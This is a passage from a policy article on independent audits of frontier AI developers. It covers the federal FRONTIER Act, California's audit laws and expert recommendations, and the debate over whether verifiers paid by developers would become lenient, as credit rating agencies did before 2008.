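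The department would have 180 days to write its rules. The largest developers would then have up to a year to be assessed, starting when the department licensed the first verifier able to take on work. At the end of November the bill was still in committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month and perhaps a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, it will have to be reintroduced in the next.

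### California's laws and November recommendations

Newsom signed the two California bills in September. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. AB 1405, by assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* makes the laws sound stronger than the article does. The article describes a framework for audits "that can assess" AI systems, and two months later the governor's advisers were still recommending that the state require independent testing. Little of the framework exists yet. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027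 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027.

Those dates come from an executive order that Newsom signed later in September. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the questions he put to a group of experts, including whether frontier developers should have verifiers permanently on site. The group's four members were Hadfield, the former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich.

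They reported on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and use, and have the power to shut a model down in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design more capable AI.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. It also reports that the state should "consider" assigning auditors itself, so that companies no longer hire their own. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors would fund a public computing service but leave the client-pays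 model unchanged.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Newsom's successor will decide whether to sign them.

Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing their models merely to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. New York's bias audits support this warning, but the law requiring them had no pass mark and weak enforcement, so a stricter law might do better.

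### Scholl's argument and the credit rating agencies

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at RAND, objects to having a market for verifiers at all. His article, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies to an earlier one by Freedman. He argues that if verifiers compete for developers' business, each will meet the government's minimum and then compete on speed and cost, because a stricter verifier loses clients.

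In some markets, buyers discourage lenient inspection. Someone buying a building wants a demanding fire inspector because they would lose the building in a fire. But a company buying AI services might prefer a lenient verifier, because the company would get new features sooner and strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

His main precedent is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks made loans, bundled them into packages to sell to investors, and paid an agency to grade how likely each package was to be repaid, with AAA as the safest grade. Investors who could not examine thousands of loans relied on these grades.

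An analyst who thought a package didn't deserve a AAA rating could refuse to give one, but the bank would then take it to a more compliant agency. The strict agency lost the fee, and investors still got a package rated AAA. Scholl adds that the government had certified the agencies, just as it would license verifiers. The penalties came about a decade later and never threatened the firms' survival, whereas the firms would have lost market share at once if they had refused to take part.

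Scholl doubts that later punishment works in accounting either. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying another large firm for fear of leaving too few. The same fear would protect AI verifiers even more. If the Commerce Department licensed three verifiers and then revoked one's licence for bad work, only two would be left to examine every large developer.

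The comparison holds best for how a company chooses and pays its assessor. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask each licensed verifier how it works and pick the least demanding. The comparison is weaker after that. A bank could take its package elsewhere before outsiders heard of a refusal, but the Commerce Department would receive a verifier's report at the same time as the developer, so dismissing the verifier would not remove the report. The bill also makes assessments compulsory for the largest developers, so Scholl's objection to companies opting in for legal protection does not apply.

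AI verifiers would be worse placed than the rating agencies in another respect. A reader points out in a comment below Scholl's article that the agencies could at least read all the loan data, while nobody can read most of what goes on inside a model. Even a verifier with no reason to be lenient could therefore be wrong.

Unlike rating agencies, most of today's evaluators are nonprofits, and METR takes no money from AI companies. But Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from others: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

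Evaluators are also attracting money. CNBC reports that METR raised pledges of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. Freedman expects more money to come in. The market he wants would attract firms that depend on fees, so METR's present conduct is weak evidence of how those firms would behave.

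### Freedman's reply, and who assigns the auditor

Freedman also worries about leniency and thinks licensing is the solution. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licensed verifier has to worry about losing its licence as well as its client. In the meantime, he regards the voluntary arrangements as "a muscle worth developing".

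This works only if the regulator can tell when a verifier approves models without checking them properly. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might do so for years before anything went wrong. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting the Commerce Department order a further assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the department may never order one, just as New York City's enforcers left a similar power unused. Freedman's reply depends on the department having staff, money and the will to upset large companies, under an administration that praises those companies for policing themselves.

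Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. Scholl notes that reformers discussed this for the rating agencies, but he argues that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's verifiers improve their methods. Freedman's proposal would then lose its main advantage over ordinary government inspection. Without random assignment, however, auditors would compete on speed.

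Scholl's dilemma is less strict than he presents it. Verifiers could compete for the regulator's approval instead of the client's if the regulator gave more assignments to those whose findings a second check confirmed. In Gujarat, paying for accuracy gave a similar incentive to auditors who could not choose which plants they audited. This would be harder in AI, where two capable teams can reach different findings even when both are careful.

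Having the government assign auditors would also give officials more power, and they could assign friendly auditors to a favoured company. Scholl himself doubts that a technical body can stay out of politics, and cites vaccines, which have been drawn into politics despite their safety record. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, with the bond-rating agencies in mind, recommends pooled funding. This would make verifiers less dependent on their clients' money without letting officials choose the verifier, but on its own it would still let developers choose their verifiers.

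California's four experts suggested only that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which is still notable because one of them, Hadfield, helped to design the competitive model. CalMatters does not report a method of assignment, random or otherwise.

### Objections and remedies

| Objection | White House accord | California's November recommendations | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
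| The company can pick a lenient auditor | It chooses freely | The state licenses auditors and might assign them | It chooses among verifiers that can lose their licence |
| The auditor checks only the company's own steps | Largely true | The state sets baseline standards | True of the compliance audit, but not of the assessment |
| Nobody has to act on a bad report | A board committee should see to repairs | The state could order an emergency shutdown | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model if the risk is imminent |
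| Audits take the place of stronger rules | Lawmakers remain free to act | Audits come with other limits, such as caps on AI that designs AI | States could not add new duties on audits |

The FRONTIER Act does the most to address narrow audits, and California's recommendations do the most to address lenient ones. The accord adds little on either problem, though the board committee it describes could become useful if a law required such committees to publish what they receive.

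The bottom right-hand cell is the most concrete evidence for the displacement claim. Broadband Breakfast reports that Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of risks. Trahan's office told Saxena that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which would include Illinois's SB 315. If California required the state to assign auditors, that would probably count as a new obligation too, so the federal bill could block the remedy that comes closest to meeting Scholl's objection.

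Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, objected to a three-year limit on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". At the same event, the tech industry's trade group argued for one national approach because companies face conflicting requirements from state to state. Those conflicts are a real burden, but a uniform federal audit would be worth having only if it were at least as strict as the state rules it replaced.

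On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. With a floor, Congress could require the assessments and California could still decide who carries them out.
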